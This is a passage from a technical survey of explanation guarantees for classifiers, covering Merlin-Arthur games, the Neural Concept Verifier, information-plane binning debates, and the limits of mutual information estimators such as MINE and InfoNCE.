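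The experiment is more encouraging than the theorem. Merlin showed one of about a dozen columns, so κ could be at most about 12. This is one of the few cases where κ has a small upper limit. But with a soundness error of 0.10 and a κ of 12, the theorem guarantees a precision of only 0.45 even if completeness is perfect, which is effectively no guarantee. The experiment shows that this particular Merlin, trained with this penalty, did not learn to cheat.

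When the two removed columns were restored, with the heavier penalty and the same soundness requirement, Merlin avoided the penalty by hiding "sex" and mostly showing "relationship", which contains entries such as "husband" and "wife". Arthur was right 71 percent of the time. This is consistent with the theory, because someone's relationship is informative about their sex regardless of who selects it. The guarantee ensures that Merlin shows informative features, but a person still has to recognise that "relationship" is a proxy for "sex" and decide whether using it is acceptable.

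### Audits of commercial classifiers

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to use such classifiers for decisions like hiring. An auditor would treat the company's past decisions as the true classes. Completeness is then automatically perfect, because those decisions are Arthur's answers to Merlin's features. The auditor would use their own Morgana to search for features that make Arthur change a decision. If the search mostly failed, the auditor could inspect Merlin's features for protected attributes, such as race and sex, and their close proxies.

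This is attractive because the auditor doesn't need to look inside the network or model the distribution of job applications. Its weak point is α, since the company may have far more computing power than the auditor. Suppose the auditor measures a soundness error of 0.02, and the company accepts and rejects equally many people. With κ and α both equal to 1, the features provide at least 0.86 bits of information about the decision. If the auditor's Morgana succeeds only a twentieth as often as the company's Merlin, the guarantee falls to 0.14 bits. A company could therefore gain from making deceptive features hard for outsiders to find, as in the example of pixels with a fixed sum.

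### Arthur's reasons and the world's

Arthur receives only the selected features, so the explanation is faithful to Arthur by design, regardless of the theorem. But this faithfulness is fairly coarse, because Arthur may be a neural network that uses only a corner of the patch it receives, and the game doesn't show which corner.

The theorem also establishes that the features are informative about the true class. But Merlin needs the true class to select the features, and in ordinary use nobody knows the true class of a new photograph. One could give Merlin another classifier's guess instead. If the guess were wrong, Merlin would be trying to convince Arthur of a wrong class, as Morgana does, and a low soundness error would mean that Arthur is rarely convinced. Arthur would then serve as a check on the guess, and the explanation would show what convinced Arthur, not how the other classifier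 arrived at its guess.

The theorem also guarantees nothing about causes. Wäldchen, both alone and with colleagues, notes that an informative feature may only be correlated with the class. A selected feature may also be unnecessary, because Merlin may leave out others that would have convinced Arthur just as well.

This matters most for anyone who hopes to explain an existing network by using its outputs as the classes in the game, which the theorem allows because it works for any two classes that the input determines. In the earlier example, the network detects only masts, and masts and flags always occur together in the photographs. Merlin could show the flag whenever the network answers "boat", and Morgana could never find a flag in a photograph that the network calls an island. The flag would then have a precision of 1, even though painting over it would change Arthur's answer but not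 the network's.

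## What is lost when features are continuous or rarely repeat?

Precision is the probability that another input with the same feature has the same class, so measuring it requires other inputs that contain the feature. In Wäldchen and colleagues' definition, an input contains a feature only if every selected value matches exactly. Suppose Merlin selects one number from each input, such as a temperature with unlimited decimal places. The probability that a second input has exactly the same temperature is zero. Precision is then conditional on an event with probability zero, and κ, a ratio of two probabilities of containing a feature, becomes zero divided by zero.

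Precision can still be estimated from a finite sample, but each feature matches only the input it came from, which has its own class, so the estimate is 1 even if the classes were assigned at random. Dasgupta and colleagues' estimator counts only other inputs, so it would give the same features a score of zero, whether or not they are informative.

This can also happen with discrete values. A greyscale pixel has 256 possible levels, so 25 pixels can take about 10⁶⁰ combinations. The handwritten digits in the previous section were an exception.

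If no matching inputs exist, one could try to make some by keeping the selected part of an image and filling in the rest. Wäldchen and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. Suppose someone selects cat-shaped pixels from an entirely black image and fills the rest with independent random values. A black cat appears and the classifier detects it, although the original image contained no cat. A generative model, which learns from data what usually surrounds the selected part, can fail in the opposite way. Suppose a faulty classifier recognises ships only by the water around them. If the explanation selects the ship, the generative model adds the water back, the classifier outputs "ship", and the fault goes unnoticed.

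### Concepts instead of pixels

*Neural Concept Verifier* (ICML 2026) keeps the Merlin-Arthur game but changes what the players exchange. A fixed, pretrained network first converts each image into a list of concept values. Merlin and Morgana each select a set number of entries from the list, and Arthur, a smaller neural network, classifies the image from those entries alone. Merlin doesn't receive the true class here, so the system can also classify new images.

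The experiments used two kinds of concepts. For CLEVR-Hans, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, the concepts are discrete properties of the objects. Merlin shows 12 of 64 entries, which can reveal a class rule such as "a small cube and a small metal sphere". For photographs, the concepts are the 10,000 most common one- and two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions. Each concept's value is a CLIP similarity score, which measures how well the phrase fits the photograph. Merlin shows 32 of these scores.

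They tested the second version on ImageNet, on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and on COCOLogic (photographs whose classes follow logical rules about the objects in them). The table gives the share of images each system classified correctly.

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | COCOLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur, with all 10,000 concepts | 86.0% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Arthur, with Merlin's 32 concepts | 83.3% | 67.0% | 75.4% |
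| Arthur, with Merlin's pixels | 15.3% | 35.1% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary network (ResNet-50) | 81.5% | 76.0% | 65.8% |

The second and third rows are completeness figures. With concepts, the game works on photographs where the pixel version mostly fails, and it beats the ordinary network on two of the three collections. On ImageNet it scores nine percentage points lower than the ordinary network. Most of that loss comes from showing Arthur only 32 of the 10,000 scores. The choice of concepts doesn't seem to be the cause, since he does slightly better than the ordinary network when he receives all the scores.

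The comparison with pixels favours concepts. On CIFAR-100, the pixel version could show only 32 of an image's 1,024 pixels, whereas each of the 32 concept scores summarises the whole photograph, so CLIP has done much of the recognition before the game begins. The vocabulary even contains some of the class names, so Merlin can show "candle" for a photograph in the class "candle". The explanation is faithful to how Arthur uses the scores, but it doesn't cover how CLIP computed them.

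Soundness was at least 97.9 percent in all three cases, and training with Morgana was essential to this. When the researchers trained Arthur without her, soundness fell to 37.9 percent on CIFAR-100 and 10.4 percent on ImageNet, but completeness remained high, and accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

Morgana apparently needs a few counterexamples in the training data, and was less help against a pattern that held throughout it. In one version of CLEVR-Hans, irrelevant properties such as the colour grey appeared with particular classes in training but not in the test. On the three-class task, the system scored 94.2 percent in the test, against 95.0 percent for a similar classifier trained without the game. When 1 percent of the training scenes broke the pattern, the system scored 97.1 percent and the other classifier 94.8 percent.

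### Why there is no figure in bits

Despite these results, *Neural Concept Verifier* reports no lower bound on information. It treats the Merlin-Arthur theorems as motivation for measuring completeness and soundness, because κ and Morgana's relative success rate α are unknown and the precision can't be checked directly.

CLIP scores have many decimal places, so two photographs almost never have exactly the same score for a phrase. Even without the scores, most sets of phrases are too specific to recur. In a sample of 32 photographs of cowboy hats, Merlin showed "fedora" and "rodeo" for about 30, but the rest of the selection varied from one photograph to the next. A reader sees the same words repeatedly, but the feature in the theorem is the full set of 32 phrases with their exact scores, which probably occurs only once.

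The theorem also covers only two classes. With a thousand classes, one has to apply it a thousand times, each time comparing one class with all the others. Because these comparisons are so unequal, there is little uncertainty to begin with, only 0.011 bits about whether a photograph shows a candle. The theorem therefore guarantees some information only if it guarantees a precision above 99.9 percent. But the guaranteed precision can never exceed the completeness for that class, which averages 67 percent on ImageNet. For a typical class, the theorem guarantees no information, even if soundness is perfect and κ and α have ideal values. Some classes may do much better than average, but the validation set has only 50 photographs of each, too few to establish completeness above 99.9 percent.

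The discrete concepts are more promising. On the three-class version of CLEVR-Hans without misleading patterns, completeness was 98.9 percent and measured soundness was 100 percent. If the classes are equally common and equally easy to classify, and the true soundness error is zero, the theorem guarantees 0.83 of the 0.92 bits available for each class.

But a perfect soundness score is hard to interpret. It could mean that no image contains a selection that Merlin uses successfully for a different class, which is the ideal case. It could also mean that some images do contain one but Morgana never finds it, in which case α is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The second possibility is a real concern because of how Morgana is trained. In Wäldchen and colleagues' digit experiments, a neural network playing Morgana became difficult to train once Arthur resisted it well, whereas an optimiser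 that searched each image separately could find new weaknesses immediately. *Neural Concept Verifier* uses a trained network as Morgana, so its soundness figures measure Arthur's resistance to that network, as the paper acknowledges. Searching each image directly for weaknesses in the trained Arthur would be a useful check.

### How many features are there in an image?

In an appendix, *Neural Concept Verifier* suggests that working with concepts also keeps κ small, because κ supposedly can't exceed the maximum number of active concepts per input. If Merlin may select only 12 concepts, for example, that limit would be 12. If this were true, the theorem would still give a very helpful guarantee of 0.37 bits per class on the three-class task, with κ = 12, α = 1 and a true soundness error of 1 percent.

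The claim doesn't follow from Wäldchen and colleagues' lemma, which bounds κ by the largest number of possible features in one input. If Merlin shows 12 concepts at a time, each combination of 12 is a separate feature. There are about 3.3 trillion ways to choose 12 entries out of 64, and more than 10⁹² ways to choose 32 phrases out of 10,000. The claim would be right if Merlin showed one concept at a time and each input had only a few active ones.

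One of Wäldchen and colleagues' examples shows that κ can be this large. One class contains a single image that is entirely red, and the other contains every image with exactly m red pixels. With six pixels and m = 2, the second class has 15 images, one for each pair of pixels. If the features are the 15 possible red pairs, each pair occurs in the all-red image but in only one of the 15 others. So κ is 15, even though Merlin shows only two pixels and each image has only six.

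No result in *Neural Concept Verifier* depends on the claim, since the paper never calculates the bound, but the correction matters to anyone who wants to calculate it. If κ could be as high as 3.3 trillion, guaranteeing any information on the three-class task would require a soundness error below about one in nine trillion. The actual κ may be far smaller, but the number of concepts that Merlin shows doesn't establish that.

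### Unlimited information in a single number

The reason exact matching fails also affects mutual information more generally. If a number between 0 and 1 is chosen at random, with all values equally likely, its binary digits are like an endless series of fair coin tosses. The first ten digits carry 10 bits and the first thousand carry 1,000, so a perfect copy of the number carries infinite information about it, as does any reversible function of it.

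Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved a version of this for neural networks. If a network has no randomness, its inputs vary continuously, and its neurons apply certain common smooth functions, then the mutual information between the input and any layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights. This holds even when deeper layers have fewer neurons because, as *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains, the network can store its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations.

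Information about the class label stays finite because it can't exceed the label's entropy, but it can become uninformative about the network. In a dataset of N different images, a layer will usually give each image slightly different activations, which are enough to identify it. The layer then carries log₂ N bits about which image it received, and all the information the image contains about the label. This is true before training as well as after, so the figure doesn't measure what the network has learned.

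The same applies to a single CLIP score. If every photograph in a collection has a different score for "candle", then that score identifies the photograph and so its label. On that collection, the "candle" score therefore has as much mutual information with the label as the whole photograph does, and so does the score for any other phrase. This measure includes information in the tenth decimal place, which Arthur presumably can't use.

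This problem caused a long dispute about how networks learn. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that a network first gains information about the label, then spends most of its training discarding information about the input. They called this second phase compression and linked it to good performance on new data. Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged the finding in 2018. They also pointed out that a layer's true information about the input is infinite if its activations vary continuously, and found that on a finite dataset of N examples it stayed at log N throughout training. If the true value never changed, the apparent compression must have come from how people measured it.

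### How bin width changes the answer

Both groups had mainly used binning, which divides each neuron's output range into intervals and treats all values in an interval as equal. This makes the information finite, but its value depends on the width of the intervals. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, illustrates this with 512 data points in four equally common classes, each of which the network places in its own cluster. The true label has an entropy of 2 bits, and identifying one of the 512 points takes 9 bits.

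| Width of the bins | Reported information about the input | Reported information about the label |
|---|---|---|
| Wide enough to hold all the clusters | about 0 bits | about 0 bits |
| One cluster in each bin | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| So narrow that each point is alone | about 9 bits | about 2 bits |

All three rows describe the same network and the same data, but the 2 bits in the last row are much weaker evidence than the 2 bits above them. Shuffling the labels at random would still give 2 bits with the narrowest bins, because each bin would hold one point and therefore one label. A precision of 1 for features that match only themselves reflects the same error.

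The reported information also depends on the scale of the network's activations. Geiger notes that widening the bins has the same effect as shrinking the activations. Halving everything a layer passes on and doubling the weights that receive it would leave the network's outputs the same, but the reported information could fall. True mutual information wouldn't change, because halving is reversible.

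Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the measurement with several bin widths on the network from the original dispute. The network had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so identifying one takes 12 bits. With wide bins, the reported information rose and fell during training, but as the bins became narrower, the curves approached a constant 12 bits. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier plots had tracked clustering, as the network moved inputs of the same class closer together. Clustering does happen during training, and binning can track it with little computation, but it isn't a loss of information.

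In larger networks, even very wide bins are too fine. Goldfeld and colleagues gave each neuron of a digit classifier only two bins, one for negative and one for positive outputs. The binned information was still close to the 13.3 bits needed to identify each of 10,000 images, at every layer and every stage of training. With m bins for each of d neurons, the binned information can be as high as d log₂ m (*Information Bottleneck*, 2021), which is 128 bits for a layer of 128 neurons with two bins each.

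### Noise and rounding inside the system

Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to each neuron while the network was running, instead of binning the activations afterwards. The noise makes two inputs with nearly equal activations hard to tell apart, so the mutual information is finite. Small amounts of noise did little harm. A digit classifier whose neurons produced values between −1 and 1 made about 50 errors on the validation images without noise, 51 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and 86 at 0.2. At 0.5, it made about 2,200.

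Geiger points out that the amount of noise affects the result in much the same way as the width of the bins. But it matters whether the noise is part of the system. If later layers receive only the noisy values, they can't use the fine details that the noise removed. The mutual information then describes a real limit on the network, although estimating it can take an enormous number of samples. If an analyst adds noise only for the calculation, the network still has access to those details, and the noise is just another kind of bin.

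*Information Bottleneck* studies networks that compute with low-precision numbers. Their activations have few enough possible values to calculate the mutual information exactly, without choosing bins. Amjad and Geiger discuss rounding a network's output with a simple decision rule, such as answering "yes" above one half. In one of their examples, the outputs of two networks both carry the full bit about the label. After the rule is applied, one network keeps the full bit and the other keeps nothing, because its outputs for the two classes are interleaved on both sides of one half. Before rounding, the mutual information was the same for both networks, even though the rule could use only one network's output.

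Later work has narrowed the problem without settling the dispute about compression. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves that the information can be finite for continuous inputs if the neurons use ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero and so can permanently discard details. It also adapts its theorems to the infinite case using binning or noise. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) uses dropout, a training technique that randomly disturbs a network's activations, as its source of noise. It found strong signs of compression, with curves quite different from those obtained by binning. But engineers usually switch dropout off after training, so these measurements may not describe the network that people use. In Geiger's review of twenty earlier studies, the evidence that compression causes good performance on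 new data was weaker than the evidence against it.

A natural compromise is to accept approximate matches, so that two photographs share a feature if all their selected scores are within some tolerance of each other. With 32 scores, the tolerance has to be very loose to produce matches. If the scores are independent and each lies within the tolerance for 10 percent of photographs, only one photograph in 10³² would match on all of them. If each range covered 80 percent of photographs, about 40 in a collection of 50,000 would match, but a range that includes most photographs gives little information about any of them.

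Approximate matches also break a step in the proof of the Merlin-Arthur theorem, which relies on Arthur giving the same answer to a feature whoever selects it. With an approximate match, Arthur receives slightly different numbers and may answer differently, so a low soundness error no longer limits how often near matches occur in the wrong class. Rounding the scores before Arthur receives them would restore the step, because he would see identical numbers. But rounding could reduce accuracy, and two nearly equal scores can still round to different values.

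Concepts that are discrete from the start avoid these problems, provided that Merlin shows only a few of them. On the three-class task, *Neural Concept Verifier* also reports results for showing 4 of the 64 entries instead of 12. Completeness fell only from 98.9 to 97.7 percent, and soundness was still 99.8 percent. The number of possible selections drops from 3.3 trillion to 635,376, so many more of them should recur. The researchers could probably have measured precision directly here and compared it with the theorem's bound, as Wäldchen and colleagues did for digits, but they reported no such test. Small selections reduce completeness more on photographs. On CIFAR-100, it falls from 83 to 69 percent with 4 concepts instead of 32.

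## Can mutual information be estimated from samples in high dimensions?

Discrete features, rounding or noise can keep mutual information finite, but calculating it still requires the joint distribution of the two variables. Researchers rarely know that distribution, so they must estimate mutual information from a sample of pairs, such as 10,000 photographs with the network's answer to each.

How well mutual information can be estimated from samples depends largely on how large it could be. A class label has only a few bits of entropy, so ordinary test data are enough to certify a useful estimate of the information about it. For a page of text or a layer of activations, some estimates are quite accurate, but nobody can guarantee a large estimate without assumptions about the data.

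### Four kinds of estimator

The classical method is KSG, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004. It measures the distance from each sampled pair (x, y) to its nearest neighbours. If knowing x narrows down y, the pairs lie closer together than they would if x and y were independent, and KSG uses this closeness to estimate the mutual information. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), a benchmark of information measures for forecasting, lists KSG as asymptotically exact, meaning its estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows. On a finite sample, the estimate can be too high or too low.

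KSG also needs far too many samples when the data have many dimensions, and even a small photograph has hundreds or thousands. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, explain that if a distribution has details a tenth as wide as its range, resolving them takes many more than 100 samples in two dimensions and many more than 10 billion in ten. They say traditional methods often break down at about ten dimensions, while *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of about twenty for KSG.

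Neural estimators don't measure distances. MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a network called a critic to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, in which x comes with the y of another example. If T(x, y) is the critic's score, the Donsker-Varadhan inequality gives, in nats,

I(X; Y) ≥ E_real[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T].

The two sides are equal when T is the logarithm of the ratio of a pair's probability among real pairs to its probability among shuffled ones.

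The inequality holds for true averages, but MINE uses sample averages, and a few rare pairs can dominate the average of an exponential. If a critic scores every real pair 20 and all 10,000 shuffled pairs in the sample 0, the estimate is 20 nats. But if one in 10,000 of all possible shuffled pairs would also score 20, the true value of the second term is about 10.8, and the bound is only 9.2 nats. A sample of 10,000 misses all such pairs 37 percent of the time. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) concludes that MINE's estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds.

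InfoNCE replaces the shuffled pairs with a matching task. The critic sees one x and K candidates for y, and has to identify the one that belongs to it. Poole and colleagues proved that the average score in this task,

E[ log ( e^T(x, y) / average of e^T(x, y′) over the K candidates y′ ) ],

is a lower bound on the mutual information. It varies much less from sample to sample than MINE's estimate, but it can't exceed log K, which is 6 bits for 64 candidates. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, show that it is too low even below that ceiling. If the true figure is 2 bits, InfoNCE gives at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 with 64. Their repair adds the possibility that none of the candidates is the right one. This made the estimates much more accurate, but they are no longer lower bounds.

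McAllester and Stratos (2020) propose the fourth approach in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. They train one model to predict X without Y and another to predict X from Y, then subtract the second model's cross-entropy from the first's. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, so the difference can be too high or too low. They compare this estimator with others on 128-dimensional Gaussian data, where the true mutual information is known exactly.

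| True information (nats) | MINE | InfoNCE, 128 candidates | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The last column uses Gaussian models, which suit Gaussian data, but models that assumed the wrong distribution did about as well. McAllester and Stratos also tuned every estimator using the true mutual information, which is unknown in practice. On real data, they estimated that related news articles share about 120 bits, and that English sentences share about 55 bits with their German translations. For randomly shuffled pairs, which share nothing, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so these figures give some idea of the error.

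### A ceiling for every certified lower bound

One might hope that a better method would combine the accuracy of the last column with a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos proved that this is impossible. Suppose a method takes N samples and reports a number B, and that for every possible distribution, the true mutual information is at least B with 99 percent probability. Then whatever distribution the data come from, if N is at least 50,

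B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

with at least 96 percent probability.

Since I(X; Y) is at most H(X), any lower bound on the information is also a lower bound on the entropy, so the proof only needs to limit lower bounds on entropy. It starts with a distribution that has a huge number of possible values, sorted from most common to rarest. It keeps the first kN² values, where k is a constant, and replaces the rest with another kN² values that share the remaining probability equally. The new distribution has only 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²).

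A sample of size N is unlikely to reveal the replacement. Each value after the first kN² has a probability below 1/(kN²), and N samples form only about N²/2 pairs, so by the birthday-paradox argument, the chance that any of these rare values appears twice is at most about 1/(2k). Without repeats, the sample doesn't show how many rare values exist. The method has to report at most ln(2kN²) for the new distribution, because the entropy is no higher than that. Since the method can't distinguish the two distributions, the same limit applies to the original. Setting k to 34 produces the probabilities in the theorem and a limit of 2 ln N + 4.2, slightly below the stated one.

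With 10,000 samples, any such method can certify at most about 23 nats. Certifying 50 nats, or 72 bits, requires ln N of at least 22.5, or about 6 billion samples. Every additional 2 bits doubles the number of samples required. To certify the 120 bits that the news articles seem to share, McAllester and Stratos would have needed about 10¹⁷ pairs of articles, but their training set had 68,348.

The paper that introduced MINE contains a theorem that seems to contradict this, stating that a moderate number of samples is enough for accurate estimates. McAllester and Stratos traced the conflict to an error in its proof. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray when each value lies in a known range. It uses the range of the critic's scores, but it should use the range of their exponentials, which is vastly larger.

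The limit applies only to methods that must work for every distribution. For example, if X and Y are Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, their mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), and a sample gives a good estimate of ρ. But the guarantee depends on the Gaussian assumption, which real images and text don't satisfy. Even with this formula, large values are hard to measure. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that a correlation one millionth short of 1 corresponds to only 6.56 nats. An error of one millionth in the correlation, roughly the precision of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, could make that figure infinite.

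### Why class labels escape the ceiling

A label with ten classes has at most 2.3 nats of entropy, and the ceiling is above 12 nats even with 50 samples, so the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from certifying nearly all the information about such a label. The variational bound that L2X uses, H(Y) minus a predictor's cross-entropy, needs only a confidence interval for the cross-entropy.

Hoeffding's inequality supplies one if the loss on a single example can't exceed some maximum F. With probability 1 − δ, the true average loss is at most the measured average plus

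F √( ln(1/δ) / 2N ).

Log loss has no maximum, because a predictor can give the right class a probability arbitrarily close to zero. A simple fix is to mix the predictor's probabilities with a uniform guess, weighted 99 percent to 1 percent. With ten classes, each class then has a probability of at least 0.001, so the loss never exceeds 10 bits. The mixing adds at most 0.015 bits to the loss.

For F = 10 bits, N = 10,000 and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 0.12 bits. A two-sided interval would have a margin of 0.14 bits, but a lower bound on the information needs only one side. If the ten classes are equally common and the measured loss is 0.50 bits, the predictor's input carries at least 3.32 − 0.50 − 0.12 = 2.70 bits about the label. This holds for photographs, text or any other input, whatever its dimension, because the inequality depends only on the losses. If the positions of the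 selected features encode the answer, the 2.70 bits include the information in that code.

The test examples must be a random sample that played no part in training. Someone who tries 100 predictors on the same examples and reports the best one needs a wider margin, about 0.19 bits. H(Y) must also be known or estimated, which is easy with ten classes because their frequencies are known by design or simple to measure.

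The calculation fails for rich outputs because of the H(Y) term. If Y is a paragraph written by a language model, the cross-entropy term still has a valid confidence interval, though a wider one. A 20-word sentence with a loss of up to 17 bits per word could have a total loss of 340 bits, which raises the margin to about 4 bits. But the calculation also needs a lower bound on the entropy of all the sentences the model might have written, and by the proof above, samples can't certify a large one.

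A claim of sufficiency avoids this problem because a low cross-entropy establishes it without estimating H(Y). Another way around it is to measure information about a small property of the text, such as whether it recommends approving a loan. By the data processing inequality, this gives a lower bound on information about the whole text, though it may miss nearly all of that information. Activations pose the same problem as text, so the ceiling matters most for claims about a model's inner workings and least for claims about labels.

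### Why a low lower bound does not show absence

Many claims about explanations require evidence that mutual information is small, such as the claim that the hidden part of a photograph is irrelevant to the label, or that a layer has discarded someone's sex. As *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out, a low value from MINE or InfoNCE doesn't establish this, for the same reason that poor predictions from the remaining features can't prove that the removed features are necessary.

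Better critics cannot fully solve this problem. Imagine 10,000 different photographs, each labelled heads or tails. In one version, someone tosses a fair coin each time a photograph arrives, even if it is a repeat, so the photograph carries no information about the label. In the other, someone has already tossed a fair coin once for every possible photograph and recorded the results in a table that determines all the labels, so the photograph carries one bit of information about the label. As long as no photograph appears twice, the two versions produce exactly the same kinds of samples.

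Any proof of absence needs a lower bound on entropy. McAllester and Stratos compare proving such a bound to proving that superintelligence doesn't exist, because the bound would show that no model, however intelligent, could reduce the loss further. They aren't surprised that such proofs are infeasible.

Upper bounds are possible when part of the distribution is known. Poole and colleagues consider a network that adds a known kind of noise to its internal representation Z. For any distribution q, the information that Z carries about the input is at most the average divergence between p(z | x), which the designer knows, and q(z). Suppose one number in the network has an average square of 1, and the network adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 before passing it on. The bound is then half a bit, whatever the network has learned. An engineer can therefore build a system with a certified limit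 on how much information passes through one part of it. This doesn't help with an ordinary network without such noise.

### Information that a given predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the quantity instead of the estimator. They first fix a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a certain design. Each predictor f can receive an input x or a blank, written ∅, and gives a probability for every output. Then

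H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](Y) that any f in V achieves,

H_V(Y | ∅) = the same when the predictor receives only the blank, and

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

This last figure is the usable information, or V-information. The family must also allow a predictor to ignore its input, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. With a suitable family of linear models, it is proportional to the variance explained in linear regression. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) describes how to estimate it in practice. A researcher trains one model with the inputs and another without them, then subtracts the first model's loss from the second's.

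In the earlier exclusive-or example, two coin tosses together carry 1 bit about whether they differ. How much of that bit is usable depends on the family. A linear classifier that receives the two tosses can't do better than guessing, so its usable information is zero. A small neural network can use the full bit. Adding the precomputed exclusive-or to the input lets the linear classifier use the full bit too.

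Computation can therefore increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. In Xu and colleagues' example, decrypting a message lets a program that reads only ordinary language predict the sender's plans. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. Usable information also depends on direction. Encrypting a message with a public key is easy but reversing the encryption is hard, so the original provides far more usable information about the encrypted version than the encrypted version does about the original.

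Samples can reveal usable information because a limited family can't exploit patterns that are too fine for the samples to show. In the coin example, only a predictor that had memorised the whole table could use the extra bit, and a simple family contains no such predictor. Xu and colleagues prove that if log f always lies between −B and B, the estimate from N samples is within

4R + 2B √( 2 ln(1/δ) / N )

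of the true value with probability 1 − 2δ. Here R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its members can fit random noise. For simple families it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

With B = 10 bits, N = 10,000 and 95 percent confidence, the second term is 0.54 bits, before adding the complexity term. The margin is wider than the 0.12 bits for held-out loss because it covers the whole family and uses the same data to choose and score the best predictor. But it limits the error in both directions, so for linear classifiers it can show that almost no usable information is present. For a network large enough to memorise random labels, R is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. Held-out loss still provides a lower bound, but training may not have found the best network in the family.

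The difference-of-entropies figure of 120 bits for news articles estimates how much one article helps a particular kind of language model predict the other, though it may not be the mutual information between them.

A guarantee about usable information applies only to the family of predictors used to measure it. Even if a linear classifier can extract nothing from the hidden features, a deep network may use them heavily. To support a claim that a network couldn't use the hidden features, the family has to include predictors at least as capable as that network. For a claim of sufficiency, a weak family is the cautious choice, because stronger predictors can also use any information that a linear classifier can. Scores for two explanations are comparable only if they use the same family.

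The explainer's own work can also increase an explanation's usable information. A program that recognises a handwritten 7 and returns the digit "7" makes the information in the pixels much more usable but reveals nothing about what another classifier relied on. Like the other quantities, usable information is an average, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that its value for a single example can be negative. If a class has a probability of 0.1 without the input and the predictor lowers it to 0.05, the value for an example of that class is −1 bit.

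### How current estimators perform

Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators and found that none was best overall. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate in low dimensions and needed the least computation. MINDE performed best when the mutual information was large and the data had many dimensions. It uses diffusion models, the kind of network that generates images by gradually removing noise, and compares one that receives Y with one that doesn't.

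MINDE's errors were still large. On Gaussian data with 64 dimensions and 128 nats of true mutual information, it estimated about 100 nats. Foresti and colleagues then rescaled each variable so that all its values were equally common. This rescaling is reversible, so the true value was still 128 nats, but the estimate fell to about 50. With small samples, MINDE tended to overestimate.

They also built tests from real images. One used pairs of handwritten digits that shared only their class, so their mutual information was 2.3 nats. On the raw pixels, MINE was off by 0.40 nats and MINDE by 0.51, while KSG and InfoNCE didn't finish within the time limit. On raw colour photographs from CIFAR-10, the critic-based estimators failed completely. But when another network first compressed each photograph to 16 numbers, KSG, MINE and InfoNCE were all within 0.03 nats of the truth. The compressed version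 can't contain more information than the pixels, so the failure on the raw photographs was due entirely to the estimators.

Work by Abdelaleem and colleagues suggests that the number of samples needed to estimate mutual information depends on the number of hidden variables that connect X and Y, and much less on the number of pixels. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional vectors from 10, 100 or 500 hidden variables, always with 4 bits of mutual information. With 10 hidden variables, 256 samples were enough for a nearly exact estimate. With 100, the estimators recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 they stayed far below the true value. These results are compatible with the ceiling, which is about 16 nats (23 bits) for 256 samples.

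Their procedure also checks for failure. It estimates the information from the whole dataset, then from halves, thirds and smaller parts. If the estimate changes in a straight line, it extrapolates to an infinite sample. Otherwise, it reports that no reliable estimate is possible. On pairs of noisy handwritten digits, 16,384 samples gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, while the true value is about 3.32. Abdelaleem and colleagues caution that the estimate can be unreliable even when the line looks straight, if the critic is too limited or its training is unstable.

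Without such precautions, small samples can produce very large errors. When *MIST* (2025) compared estimators on 300 to 500 samples, MINE had an average error score of about 120,000, against 27 for KSG and 32 for InfoNCE.

The margin of 0.12 bits for the noisy digits happens to match the one from Hoeffding's inequality, but the two rest on different assumptions. Hoeffding's margin holds for any distribution and any predictor, as long as the test examples are a random sample. The margin from Abdelaleem and colleagues depends on X and Y being connected by a small number of hidden variables. That is plausible when X and Y share only a class label, but much less certain when the goal is to measure everything a layer of activations contains about a paragraph of text.

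## Are there limits that no explanation method can pass?

The ceiling on certified mutual information limits what anyone can prove about an explanation from samples. Other theorems limit explanations themselves, including how often a method must query a model to find the relevant features, how short an exact description of a model can be, and what a user can conclude about a model from an explanation of one output. Each theorem has its own definition of an explanation, so a method can be exempt from one limit and still be subject to another.

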